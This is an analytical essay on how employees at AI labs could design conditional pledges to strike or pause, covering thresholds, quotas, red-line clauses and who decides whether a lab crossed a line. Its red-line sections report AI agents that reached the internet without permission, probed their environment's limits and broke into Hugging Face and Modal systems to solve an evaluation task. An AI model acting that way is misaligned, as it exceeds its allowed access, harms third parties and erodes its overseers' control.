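The experiment in Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) may be the most relevant to employee pledges, because its participants faced a yes-or-no choice, as an employee deciding whether to sign does. Tabarrok, Cason and Zubrickas had participants play property owners whose land a buyer wanted to combine. The sale went through only if enough owners agreed, and an owner who held out while the others sold could earn more than they did. An employee has the same reason to let her colleagues strike without her. The experiment tested a bonus for owners who agreed to a sale that then fell through. By the second half of the sessions, the bonus had raised the number of agreements by 35%,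 and groups reached the threshold nearly twice as often.

These results are encouraging for fundraisers, but an organiser at an AI lab should be careful with them. The man who invented the contract helped run two of the three experiments. The stakes were also tiny, since the average project in the two-minute campaigns was worth about $1.20 in real money to each student, and a 20% bonus was large by comparison. A 20% bonus on the $40,000 cost of stopping work would be $8,000 per signer, and the researchers found that even cutting the bonus from 20% to 10% lowered the success rate. Most importantly, nobody in these experiments could go back on a promise, because the experimenters took the money when a campaign reached its target.

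### When the promise is to act

An organiser who holds $40,000 from each of 300 donors can spend the money as soon as the last donor pays, without any further decision from the donors. Employees who pledge to stop work must each decide again, once they learn that the threshold has been met, whether to stop.

If nothing enforces the promise, the payoffs on that day are the ones in the top row of the table. A signer can again lose $150,000, because keeping her word when too many others break theirs leaves her in the same position as someone who walked out with no pledge. The researcher was willing to sign at a 1.7% chance of success, but to follow through she again needs to be 71% sure that enough colleagues will too. An unenforced pledge therefore helps much less than a refund. It can't lower the confidence she needs, so it helps only if seeing 300 signatures makes her more confident.

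Cason and colleagues cite an analysis of a well-known public goods experiment and its 17 replications, which found that 62% of contributors were conditional cooperators, people who contribute if others do. Such people may be willing to keep a promise if they expect their colleagues to keep it too, but the arithmetic is less favorable in large groups.

Suppose a pledge needs 300 signers to take effect, exactly 300 people sign, and each is 99% likely to follow through. The chance that the other 299 all stop work is then only about 5% for any one signer. For her to be 71% sure that they all will, each would have to be about 99.9% reliable. A pledge that takes effect with the bare minimum of signers is therefore close to useless unless something forces them to act.

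Collecting more signatures than the action needs makes the walkout more likely to succeed, but it also gives each signer more reason to break the pledge. If 330 people sign and each is 95% likely to follow through, the chance that at least 300 of them stop work is above 99.9%. The researcher can then keep her promise with confidence, but the chance that the free rider's decision will settle the outcome is less than 1 in 1,000. He saves $40,000 by staying at his desk, and his expected loss from the risk of ruining the walkout is less than $50. Every other signer can do the same calculation. If 31 of the 330 act on it, the walkout fails, and the 299 people who kept their word lose $150,000 each.

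Collecting more signatures than the action needs protects it if a few people back out, but also gives every signer an excuse to back out. This problem hardly arises with money, since donors can't take back their deposits just because the campaign raised more than it needed. With actions, the organisers need signers to feel bound by something outside the model, such as shame or a legal penalty. A later section considers whether deposits, contracts or reputation could do this, and the next section discusses how large the margin of extra signatures should be.

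Signing is also riskier when people pledge actions instead of money. A donor gets her money back if the campaign fails, but an employee whose pledge fails has still put her name on a list of people willing to strike, which is most dangerous to her when the list is short. If there is a 10% chance that the list leaks and the lab treats her as it would treat a failed striker, her expected cost of signing is $15,000 instead of $1,000, and she should sign only if she thinks the pledge has at least a 25% chance of success. A failure payment would have to exceed $15,000, 30 times what the 2023 contract offered, to persuade someone who expects failure to sign.

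The LessWrong pledge of May 2026 would also let people withdraw before the threshold is met, which Cason and colleagues didn't allow in their campaigns. The total in those campaigns could never fall, so it was a reliable sign of progress, whereas a count of signatures that people can remove is weaker evidence.

Finally, neighbours can find out what a streetlight costs before they start collecting, but nobody knows how many employees have to stop work before a lab gives in. Nitzan and Romano (1990), in *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost*, found that groups that have to contribute before they know the cost of a good often provide too little of it in every equilibrium, whereas with a known cost at least one equilibrium avoids this. For lab employees, the result could be worse than too few signatures. If the organisers set the threshold at 300 but the lab would hold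 out against anything less than 500, the pledge takes effect, all 300 signers stop work, and each of them loses $150,000 without the lab giving in.

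## How many signers should be required, and from which labs?

A pledge with a low threshold may take effect with too few signers to influence the lab, while one with a high threshold may never take effect. The organisers have to pick a number without knowing how many employees would sign.

Suppose they guess that 200, 400 or 600 employees are willing to sign, and that the lab would yield to 100, 300 or 500 strikers. Suppose also that the nine combinations are equally likely, and that everyone who is willing signs and keeps her word. With a threshold of 200, the pledge always takes effect, and the strikers win in six cases and lose in three. Raising the threshold to 400 prevents two of the three defeats but also one of the six wins. At 600, the strikers never lose, but they win in only three cases, and the pledge doesn't take effect in the other six.

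Someone outside the lab who only wants the project stopped should choose a threshold of 200. The signers may prefer a higher one, because they bear the losses when a walkout fails. In the earlier example, a win is worth $60,000 to each signer and a failed walkout costs each $150,000. With those figures, an employee who would sign in every case can expect to lose $10,000 with a threshold of 200, gain about $17,000 with 400, and gain $20,000 with 600. Organisers who care mostly about the public benefit will therefore be tempted to set a lower threshold than the signers should accept.

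The number of signatures required also has to allow for people who back out. If 300 employees must stop work, and each signer has an independent 95% chance of following through, 323 signatures give at least a 95% chance that 300 will stop. If each signer is only 80% likely to follow through, the organisers need 391 signatures, and at 50% they need 641. Colleagues tend to back out together, so the safe margin is larger than these figures suggest.

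### How one person can stop a cascade

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) studied groups in which each person joins an action once she has seen enough others join. He used "threshold" for the number of people she must see join first. "Personal threshold" is a clearer name here, because the number of signatures a pledge requires is also a threshold.

His best-known example is a crowd of 100 people on the edge of a riot. Their personal thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person at 0 breaks a window without waiting for anybody. The person at 1 then joins, which is enough for the person at 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. Granovetter then replaced the person whose personal threshold is 1 with someone whose personal threshold is 2. The first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins, and the riot ends with one rioter. A newspaper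 would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, though the two crowds differ by only one person.

Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, state the general rule that a cascade reaches all N members of a group only if, for every number L from 0 to N − 1, more than L people have a personal threshold of L or lower. In the second crowd, only one person has a threshold of 1 or lower, so the cascade stops after one person.

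More realistic crowds can be just as sensitive. Granovetter tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. As he increased the spread, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. He also imagined crowds of 100 drawn at random from a city where thresholds are evenly spread. About 37% of these crowds contain nobody willing to start, and another 14% contain one starter but nobody willing to be second, so just over half end with one rioter or none.

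Granovetter listed strikes among the uses of his model, and expected teachers without tenure to wait for more colleagues to join than teachers with tenure would. Lab employees differ in a similar way. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race* points out that people on the H-1B, a common American work visa, have 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing their job.

An assurance contract can get a group past a gap like the one in the second crowd, because nobody has to act first. Even the most cautious person there needs only 99 others to act, so all 100 would sign a pledge that required all 100. A threshold of 50 would also work. Fifty people need 49 others or fewer, so they could sign and act together. The person who needs to see 50 would then join, followed by the person who needs 51, until everybody had joined. The organisers may therefore be able to set the threshold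 well below the number of people they eventually want, as long as everyone else can see the signers act.

The gap can reappear while people are signing. Being on a short list is risky, so an employee may refuse to sign until 20 others have, and a public count can stall as the riot did. A count stuck at 27 could mean that only 27 people care, or that the colleague who would have signed next never heard about the pledge.

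Staged thresholds could help. For example, the organisers might announce the total once 50 people had signed, ask signers to refuse one project at 150, and ask them to stop work at 300. Some people who would never be among the first to sign up for a strike might agree to be among the first 50 in an announcement, which might then bring in colleagues who were waiting for 50 others to sign. But if hardly anyone's personal threshold lies between 50 and 150, the count will publicly stall at the first stage. A survey should therefore ask employees whether they would sign and how many colleagues would have to sign first, so that the organisers can set the stages to match the answers.

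Friends can have extra influence on a person's decision to join. In another of Granovetter's examples, a person will join once half the crowd has, and 48 of 100 have. If 15 of her 20 friends are among them and she counts each friend twice, she sees 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins. Keeping the names on a pledge secret would remove this effect. The loss may not matter much, because in his simulations friendships rarely lifted the stalled riot above five or ten people, and they often stopped the cascade that had reached all 100 without them.

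Macy and Evtushenko found that large groups are less fragile if people are a little unpredictable. They repeated Granovetter's bell-curve example at the critical spread of 12.2. When everybody followed their threshold exactly, about a quarter of the groups of 100 reached nearly full participation and the rest failed. When people sometimes joined too early or dropped out by mistake, nearly all the groups reached full participation within 25 rounds. Groups of 1,000 took ten rounds, while groups of ten remained hard to predict. A pledge across a whole lab may therefore depend less on any one person than a pledge within a small team. In these simulations, though, joining on impulse carries no risk. Few researchers will risk their jobs on impulse, so the results are a better guide to signatures that people can withdraw than to walkouts.

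### Totals, shares and quotas

The LessWrong pledge sets a quota of N signers at each of seven labs. Suppose 200 people at each lab consider signing, and each signs independently with probability 0.3. Each lab would then get 60 signatures on average and have a 94.9% chance of reaching at least 50. The chance that all seven labs reach 50 is 0.949^7, or about 70%. If the pledge instead required 350 signatures in total from any of the labs, it would almost certainly succeed.

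In this example, a small change to the terms would reverse most of the drop. The chance returns to about 95% if the organisers lower the quota from 50 to 45, or if they keep it at 50 and let any one lab miss it.

The example favors quotas, however, because it assumes that people at every lab are equally likely to sign. If people at one of the seven labs sign with a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.3, that lab has only a 5% chance of reaching 50 signers, and the chance that all seven do falls from 70% to 4%. Reaching 350 signers in total would still be nearly certain. Allowing one lab to miss the quota would bring the chance of success back up to about 74%.

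It is also unrealistic to assume that employees decide independently. People at one lab have the same managers, hear the same announcements and watch one another. Suppose the employees at each lab are equally likely to be worried, in which case 40% sign, or calm, in which case 20% do. The average is still 30%, but a single lab now has a 52% chance of reaching 50 signers. If the mood at each lab is independent of the others, the chance that all seven reach the quota is about 1%. If a shared shock, such as the Hugging Face break-in, puts every lab in the same mood, the chance is about 50%. A quota at every lab is therefore much easier to meet just after an event that alarms the whole industry.

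Despite these odds, quotas make sense because a total of 350 could consist of 200 people at one lab and 150 at another. Those two labs would slow down while the other five carried on, which is what labs fear, according to Axios. The most cautious employees are probably concentrated at certain labs, so a total count could help the labs where people worry least.

Setting the threshold as a share of staff, such as 5% at each lab, adjusts for size, since fifty people are a large part of a small research lab but a tiny part of Google. But the organisers would need reliable staff numbers, and the target would change as labs hired. A lab with 10,000 employees would need 500 signers, and if it grew to 12,000, it would need 100 more.

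Another option is to give extra weight to people whom the lab would struggle to replace. If each person who trains the largest models counts for five points and everyone else for one, then 40 of them and 100 other employees would total 300 points. This would fit Alexander's view that a dozen of the best researchers could make a company negotiate. It would also make each of the 40 more likely to determine whether the pledge reaches its threshold, so they would have less excuse to leave the strike to others. But somebody has to decide who gets five points, and a researcher who learns that she gets only one may not sign. It seems simpler to set two minimums, such as 300 signers overall and 30 who train models.

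### The July signatures

The best evidence on how many people might sign comes from *Pacing the Frontier*, the letter that asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI. In akrolsmir's copy, from 28 July, 533 of the 1,134 signers were at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Most of the other 18 were at smaller companies such as Thinking Machines and Inherent. None was listed at xAI, Alibaba or DeepSeek. The software blogger Simon Willison saw 1,324 signers in early August, an increase of about a sixth within a week.

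These signers were a small part of the workforce. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thezvi reports that Andrew Trask compared the first evening's signatures with staff numbers from LinkedIn and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind, or about 4% overall. The DeepMind figure is probably too high, because Trask's count of 199 signers seems to cover all of Google, including its cloud business, while his staff total of 10,219 seems to cover only DeepMind. LinkedIn profiles are also a rough guide to who works where, but Anthropic's lead is so large that better data would be unlikely to remove it.

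The table applies several possible rules to these signatures, as if every signature on the letter had been a pledge.

| Rule | Result with the July signatures |
|---|---|
| 1,000 signers in total | Met, with 1,134 |
| 5% of staff at each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Not met, because only Anthropic passed 5% |
| 50 signers at each of the seven labs on the LessWrong list | Not met, because xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek had none |
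| 50 signers at any four of the seven | Met by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta |
| 100 signers who train large models | Unknown, because many signers gave no job title or a vague one |

The first rule would have put most of the burden on Anthropic and OpenAI, which supplied 863 of the signatures, about three-quarters of the total.

Far fewer people would have signed a real pledge than signed the petition. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said he had talked to many signers and "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Anthropic publicly supported the petition on the day it came out, and OpenAI endorsed it too (Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*). Employees at either company therefore risked far less by signing than they would by walking out.

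thezvi thinks the letter's wording was deliberately mild. It asked only for preparation, so people who thought it too early to slow down could still sign, and he believes many of the signers would not have signed if it had said "stop". If one in ten of the July signers were willing to walk out, which is an invented rate, there would be about 53 at Anthropic, 33 at OpenAI, 19 at Google and six at Meta, so only Anthropic would meet even a quota of 50. Some people may have skipped the letter because it was too weak and would sign something stronger, but probably not enough to make up the difference.

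The 4% figure counts every signer equally, so it may understate their importance. thezvi noted that the organisers seem to have focused on senior people, and that far more than 4% of the industry's best-known names signed. But several of the best-known signers run the companies, and it is unclear what it would mean for them to strike.

### Who counts

The July signers included a chief executive, recruiters, account executives, a company lawyer and a consultant. The LessWrong pledge would also be open to any employee of the listed labs, although signers would promise to stop work on advancing AI models. A recruiter could therefore help to trigger the pledge and keep her promise without changing anything about her work.

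One solution is to let everyone sign but count only the people who have such work to stop. The $500 contract went further and was open only to engineers. But job titles don't reliably show who does this work. Many of the July signers at OpenAI and Anthropic have the title "Member of Technical Staff", and the teams that some signers listed ranged from mobile apps to pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. The organisers would have to ask signers what they work on and trust the answers. They would also have to decide whether to count people who support the research indirectly. A recruiter who refuses to hire researchers slows the lab down, but much later than an engineer who stops a training run.

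Contractors raise a similar difficulty. Some do work that a lab would miss if they stopped, but a contractor may have several clients or be employed by another firm, so the organisers would find it harder to decide which lab's quota she counts towards.

Executives probably shouldn't count toward the required number of signers. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* quotes the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky on the letter's signers: "It is their company. They could just stop." This is reasonable to say to a chief executive, who can order a slowdown without waiting for 300 colleagues, but it is unfair to the engineers who signed. A research manager is somewhere in between. She can move her team to other work, but her team may feel pressed to sign if they know she has signed. The organisers could accept managers' signatures and leave them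 out of the count.

The organisers also need a rule for signers who leave their lab. Jacob Coxon signed the July letter as an Anthropic employee and resigned in September. Under the LessWrong pledge, he would have been expected to withdraw his signature when he left. That makes sense, because a former employee has no work to stop, but the count then falls whenever a worried signer resigns. If 290 of the required 300 people have signed, a lab that finds out who some of them are could also cut the count to 270 by firing 20. The organisers could discourage this by continuing to count anyone the lab dismisses, although the walkout would then be slightly smaller. Asking signers to confirm every few months would identify people who had left quietly or changed labs.

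Even an accurate estimate of how many signers are needed may become outdated. thezvi argues that AI employees will probably lose their leverage. If that is because models take over more of the research, 300 strikers will matter less next year than now. A pledge should therefore have an end date, after which the organisers can try again with a new number. The $500 contract had an end date, but the LessWrong pledge doesn't mention one.

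### Labs that don't take part

The reader who thought a year-long pause would need people from xAI based the estimate on scores from the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 the leading model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 160. Meta's best model, released a month earlier, scored 155, and xAI's, released three months earlier, scored 154. The reader assumed that the leaders gain 13.6 points a year. At that rate, Meta's five-point gap equals 4.4 months of progress and xAI's six-point gap equals 5.3. Subtracting the time since each model's release leaves 3.4 months for Meta and 2.3 for xAI, which is roughly how one gets the reader's range of two to five months.

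Meta may be the easier of these two followers to bring into a pledge, since 62 of its staff signed the July letter. Nobody at xAI signed, and thezvi called its absence conspicuous. xAI, which the reader thought essential for a long pause, is therefore one of the labs least likely to meet a quota.

The estimate assumes that the followers would keep up their speed while the leaders paused, but they might slow down if they learn partly from the leaders' models. Willison reports that Dario Amodei has called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's model. A lab that relies heavily on distillation would slow down without new models to copy, so a pause among the leaders could last longer than the gap suggests. However, the lab could still catch up with the models the leaders had already released.

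The reader gave no figure for the Chinese labs, because DeepSeek's newest model had not been scored. Critics of the July letter nevertheless raised those labs as their first concern. The economist Christian Catalini, quoted in The Next Web, asked, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" Requiring signatures at Alibaba and DeepSeek would answer his objection, but the pledge would then probably never take effect. Staff there face the risk from their government that the proposal's author mentioned, have fewer examples of such collective action to follow, and could lose more than their jobs.

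The organisers could also protect signers from Chinese competition by leaving the Chinese labs out of the count, keeping the pause to about two months, and letting signers go back to work early if any lab outside the pledge overtook theirs. The reader estimated that the leaders could stop for two months without losing their lead to Meta or xAI, though nobody in that discussion knew whether the same was true of DeepSeek. But two months is very little time for safety research or for governments to act, and some employees would probably decide that such a short pause wasn't worth the risk to their jobs.

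## What would count as crossing a red line, and who would decide?

Even after enough people have signed a pledge that depends on the lab's conduct, they have to agree on whether the lab has crossed the red line. Suppose the action needs 300 people, and 330 have signed and would all keep their word. If the wording is so loose that each signer has an 80% chance of concluding that the lab crossed the line, about 264 will stop work and the action will fail.

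For a red line to be usable, signers must be able to find out that the lab has crossed it, and the wording should leave them little to argue about. The crossing must also come early enough for a work stoppage to make a difference, and the lab shouldn't be able to change the line by editing a document.

It is hard to meet all four at once. The earliest signs of danger usually appear in training logs and test results that only a few employees read, and a problem may already have done damage by the time several hundred signers hear about it. The most exact definitions of dangerous AI are in the labs' own safety policies, which the labs can rewrite. Signers can copy a definition into the pledge and date it, but it may become obsolete. For example, OpenAI's 2023 safety policy allowed the company to release only models rated "medium" or lower after safeguards, so the release of a model with a higher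 rating would have made a natural red line. The next version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped the "low" and "medium" levels and no longer tracked persuasion as a category of severe risk, so signers would have had trouble applying their line as written.

### If-then commitments

The labs' safety policies are also conditional promises. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, calls them if-then commitments in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the company must have certain protections in place and will delay development or release until it does.

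Karnofsky's main example of a dangerous capability is coaching a malicious person to make and release a weapon of mass destruction. He suggests a threshold where the coaching would give someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months a better than 10% chance of success. Nobody can test this directly, because the test would involve making the weapon. Evaluators set the model easier tasks instead, such as answering questions about biology. A model that fails these is unlikely to be much help with a weapon, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. Karnofsky proposes that the company leave a buffer by acting when the results suggest the capability is near.

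Anthropic found that a model can stay inside such a buffer for a long time. By February 2026 its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Anthropic (2026) calls this a "zone of ambiguity". A pledge to stop work when danger is possible would have taken effect during this period, while one that requires proof of danger might never take effect.

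### Four draft clauses

The table gives draft wording for each main type of red line. In a pledge, this wording would come after a peer condition such as "if at least 300 of us have signed, and".

| Type | Draft wording | First to know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability result | "The lab announces that a model has reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, as defined in April 2025, or that it cannot rule this out." | Staff who test models | The lab controls both the tests and the announcement |
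| Breach of safety policy | "The lab trains or releases a model without the safeguards that its policy required on the date of this pledge, or withdraws its promise to pause until they are ready." | Staff who check compliance | A trivial breach could trigger it |
| Prohibited contract | "The lab signs or renews a contract that lets its models choose and attack people without a person approving each attack." | Lawyers, sales staff and executives | The contract may be secret |
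| Incident | "A model built by the lab enters another organisation's computer systems without permission, whatever the purpose." | Security staff at the lab or the victim | The harm has already begun |

The contract clause would address the kind of concern behind the February 2026 staff letter on military uses. It would be triggered early, because a company signs a contract before anyone uses the model under it. But pledge signers might never see the terms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists national security restrictions and contractual obligations among the reasons for withholding material from published risk reports. If the terms became known, the lab could reply that a person supervises the system, even if that person has only a few seconds to cancel an attack. The draft therefore requires a person to approve each attack.

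### Anthropic's promise to pause

Each of the other three clauses corresponds to an event in 2026. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy kept its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with one that makes narrower promises about delay. The company will delay highly capable models if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all the competitors with such models can make a strong case that theirs are safe and it can't yet match them.

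A clause covering only breaches would not have taken effect. Anthropic said it had introduced the relevant safeguards even when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, and it changed the policy openly. The second half of the draft applies here because it covers withdrawing the promise to pause. Signers could have known about the withdrawal the same day, since Anthropic published the new text and its reasons together.

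Anthropic would probably have replied, as it did publicly, that if one developer pauses alone, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It could have added that the new policy introduced regular risk reports and, in some cases, outside review. It might also have said that it had narrowed its promise, not withdrawn it, so the draft should say "withdraws or adds exceptions to". According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely thought the change amounted to breaking its commitments. Signers could easily have disagreed too, particularly if their pledge had depended on whether Anthropic had "weakened" its policy, because the new version was weaker on pausing and stricter on reporting.

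The first half of the draft has the opposite problem of being too easy to trigger. Anthropic (2026) admits in its log of changes to the policy that it once finished a round of evaluations three days late. A careless clause about "any breach" could have obliged 300 people to stop work because of that delay. Under its rules for handling staff complaints, the company promises to notify the board promptly when a reported breach is substantiated and involves a "material safety risk". A pledge could use the same two conditions as a filter.

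### The Hugging Face break-in

The incident clause would have taken effect in July, but signers couldn't have known immediately. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July. Two days earlier, an agent had taken control of a customer's program on Modal, another cloud company. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but didn't know whose it was. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents on 20 July and disclosed this the next day, ten days after they first ran commands on the servers.

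Signers could have drawn the line earlier, at unauthorised internet access. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, more than six weeks before they entered Hugging Face, and an internal team noticed some of this activity in late May. A pledge triggered at that point might have prevented the break-in. But the significance of what the team had seen wasn't clear to the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July, so signers in other departments or at other labs would have had little chance of hearing about it. Such an early line could also be crossed often. OpenAI's investigation found that agents had increasingly probed the limits of their environment during one training run, and employees won't stop work every time an agent finds a gap in a test system.

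OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", so it would not have denied the facts, but it might have pointed to its agents' purpose. Fortune (2026) quotes its statement that they were acting only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. This is why the draft says "whatever the purpose".

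The harder objection to answer would have been that OpenAI was already dealing with the problem. It isolated the model most responsible and paused some work in which models could run code or reach the internet. Commercial contracts often give a party that breaks a term a set period to fix the breach. A pledge could likewise give the lab 14 days to stop the activity and let outside investigators in. Signers would have to agree on those remedies beforehand, or the lab could offer just enough to divide the signers.

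### Astra's Critical rating

The capability clause would have taken effect on 7 August, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI had come to that conclusion the night before. Without the words "cannot rule this out", signers would have waited 25 more days, until OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September.

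A model reaches the Critical level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's expert assessments found that Astra could break through the defences of a hardened browser and gain full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI judged that these findings, together with its other tests, were enough to place Astra at that level. A company trying to avoid a strike could have argued that two systems are not "many". A signer might also have argued that the Hugging Face agents met the second condition in July, although OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, below Critical.

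OpenAI would have replied that Astra's safeguards were good enough. It said so in the same announcement as the rating, and reported that Astra never tried to attack the surrounding systems in tests where GPT-5.6 Sol did so 56% of the time. Some signers would have accepted this, because they object to a powerful model only if it is dangerous and lacks safeguards.

Employees might prefer a clause based on OpenAI's own rule. Its 2025 framework said that if a model reached the Critical level, the company would halt further development until it had specified the safeguards the model needed. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. On 28 August, it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra, four days before it announced the Critical rating. OpenAI also said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework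 before any model reached the Critical level, but its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, still described the update as planned.

A signer could argue that the restart broke the rule, because OpenAI already suspected that Astra was Critical and hadn't finished rewriting its standards. OpenAI could answer that the rule applied only once it had rated Astra Critical, and that it had introduced new safety and security requirements before restarting. Both readings are defensible, so somebody would have had to choose between them.

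### Who decides

The simplest arrangement is for each signer to decide for herself. Nobody has to share confidential information, and there is no single judge for the lab to pressure. This works well for a person acting alone. The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after concluding that neither it nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly". His red line was vague, but he didn't need 300 other people to interpret it the same way in the same week.

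A vote would turn the signers' separate opinions into one answer that they all learn together. But a free rider could vote that the lab hasn't crossed the line, which would let him avoid acting without breaking his promise. Signers would also have different information. Anthropic shares its unredacted risk reports with staff who have regular clearance, and OpenAI lets employees request a summary of test results, but employees can't simply forward these to voters at another lab.

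The organisers could instead name a panel of, say, a retired judge, a security expert and a former lab researcher. Arbitration is a good model. The parties agree in advance on the arbitrators, the question and the deadline, and they accept the decision as final. Arbitrators also have to disclose conflicts of interest. The lab wouldn't be a party to the pledge, but the panel could give it five days to respond, which would catch some mistakes before anyone stopped work.

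The panel would have trouble getting evidence. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns, but this doesn't let employees share confidential test results. A cautious panel would rely on public documents and whatever employees can lawfully tell it. Those sources might be enough to assess the February policy change, but they wouldn't have revealed the break-in in early July.

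An outside evaluator with access to the lab's systems could see more. Anthropic's rules for the reviewers of its risk reports would be a reasonable starting point. Reviewers must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the review can't have close personal relationships with anyone there. Their income and reputation shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Anthropic selects the reviewers, but since April 2026 a trust that helps oversee the company has had to approve its choices. An evaluator chosen by the signers would be more independent, but the lab could deny it access.

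Outside evaluators are also slow. Anthropic asks its reviewers for public comments within 30 days. A 30-day review that began on 7 August would have ended on 6 September, five days after OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards sufficient. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their independent investigation of the Hugging Face break-in 36 days after OpenAI's disclosure.

Evaluators can also raise false alarms. Suppose a lab crosses a line in one quarter out of 20, and an evaluator detects 90% of crossings but raises a false alarm in 5% of the other quarters. Over 20 quarters, it would raise an average of 0.9 true alarms and 0.95 false ones, so about half of its alarms would be false. If the pledge required a second, equally accurate evaluator to agree, and their errors were unrelated, the averages would fall to 0.81 true alarms and about 0.05 false ones. The signers would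 miss 19% of crossings instead of 10%, which may be worth it when each false alarm costs them weeks of pay. In practice, both evaluators would probably depend on the same information from the lab, so the second one would help less.

Finally, the pledge could rely on what the lab itself announces. Signers would learn of a crossing at once, and the lab could hardly dismiss its own finding as a false alarm. But this would punish the lab for being honest. If rating Astra as Critical had meant a strike, OpenAI's leaders would have had a strong reason to rate it High instead. They had the discretion to do so, because the framework leaves these ratings to "holistic judgment" and lets the leadership reject its internal safety group's recommendations. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already described the cybersecurity threshold for High as vague and the one for Critical as extremely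 high.

Some insurance policies pay out when a measurement from a named source passes a set figure, such as the wind speed at a particular weather station. This avoids arguments over claims because nobody has to assess the damage. A pledge could similarly depend on a deleted sentence in a policy, a public statement by the victim of a break-in, or a rating from a named evaluator. It could also depend on a lab failing to publish a promised report. Anthropic, for example, has promised a risk report every three to six months, and anyone can see whether one is overdue. This would help with the problem of punishing honesty, since the lab couldn't protect itself by publishing nothing. A pledge could also depend on legal findings, because OpenAI (2026) has published a framework linking its safety practices to requirements in California and the European Union, but a regulator might take far longer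 than an evaluator to reach a decision.

The disadvantage, which insurers call basis risk, is that the measurement may not match the damage. A storm can destroy a house while the weather station records only moderate wind. A lab could likewise do something terrible that none of the listed triggers covers.

### Vague lines and precise ones

The best argument for a vague line, such as "the lab acts with reckless disregard for public safety", is that a specific one could miss risks nobody has thought of yet. Karnofsky warns that these may be the most important ones. Few people drafting a pledge in early 2026 would have thought to mention agents turning a store of software packages into a secret message board. Anthropic had the same difficulty with its own policy and decided that specific lists of safeguards for future models were too rigid. A vague line can also attract more people, because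 someone worried about weapons and someone worried about losing control of AI can both sign it.

Signers who agree to a vague red line may not discover that they disagree about what it means until it is time to act. A vague line also makes it easier to back out without embarrassment. A signer who keeps working after the lab withdraws a promise named in the pledge has plainly broken his word. But if the pledge only mentions "reckless" conduct, he can say he doesn't consider the lab's conduct reckless, and he may be sincere. Managers can't avoid crossing a line if they don't know where it is, so a vague threat also gives them less reason to change their plans.

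Precise wording also protects signers against gradual changes to a company's policy. Anthropic revised its policy three more times in the three months after February. It described two of the April changes as clarifications that didn't significantly alter the substance, and said a May change to the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons would better match the danger it had in mind. These explanations may well be right, but employees who compare each version only with the one before it could accept a long series of small changes that they would have rejected all at once. A sentence in the pledge with a date on it would give them the same wording to compare each version with.

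The organisers could combine the two approaches. Crossing any of a few precise lines would trigger the pledge automatically, while a general clause covering "any other act of similar gravity" would require both a panel's finding and a two-thirds vote of signers. The general clause would be slow and hard to use, so people who signed mainly because of it might be disappointed. The Hugging Face break-in would have fallen under a precise line. Anthropic's February revision would have needed the general clause, unless the pledge had already listed removing the promise to pause as a red line.

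## Should signers promise to quit, to refuse certain work, or to speak out?

Once signers agree that a lab has crossed a red line, the schemes proposed so far would have them quit, strike or leave capabilities work for some months. Signers could also promise something smaller, such as refusing one project while continuing their other work, or publishing a joint statement under their own names.

Several hundred people have to sign the pledge and then keep their word, and both become less likely the more they would have to give up. This is a drawback of promising to quit, which otherwise looks like the strongest of the three options.

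### What each action costs

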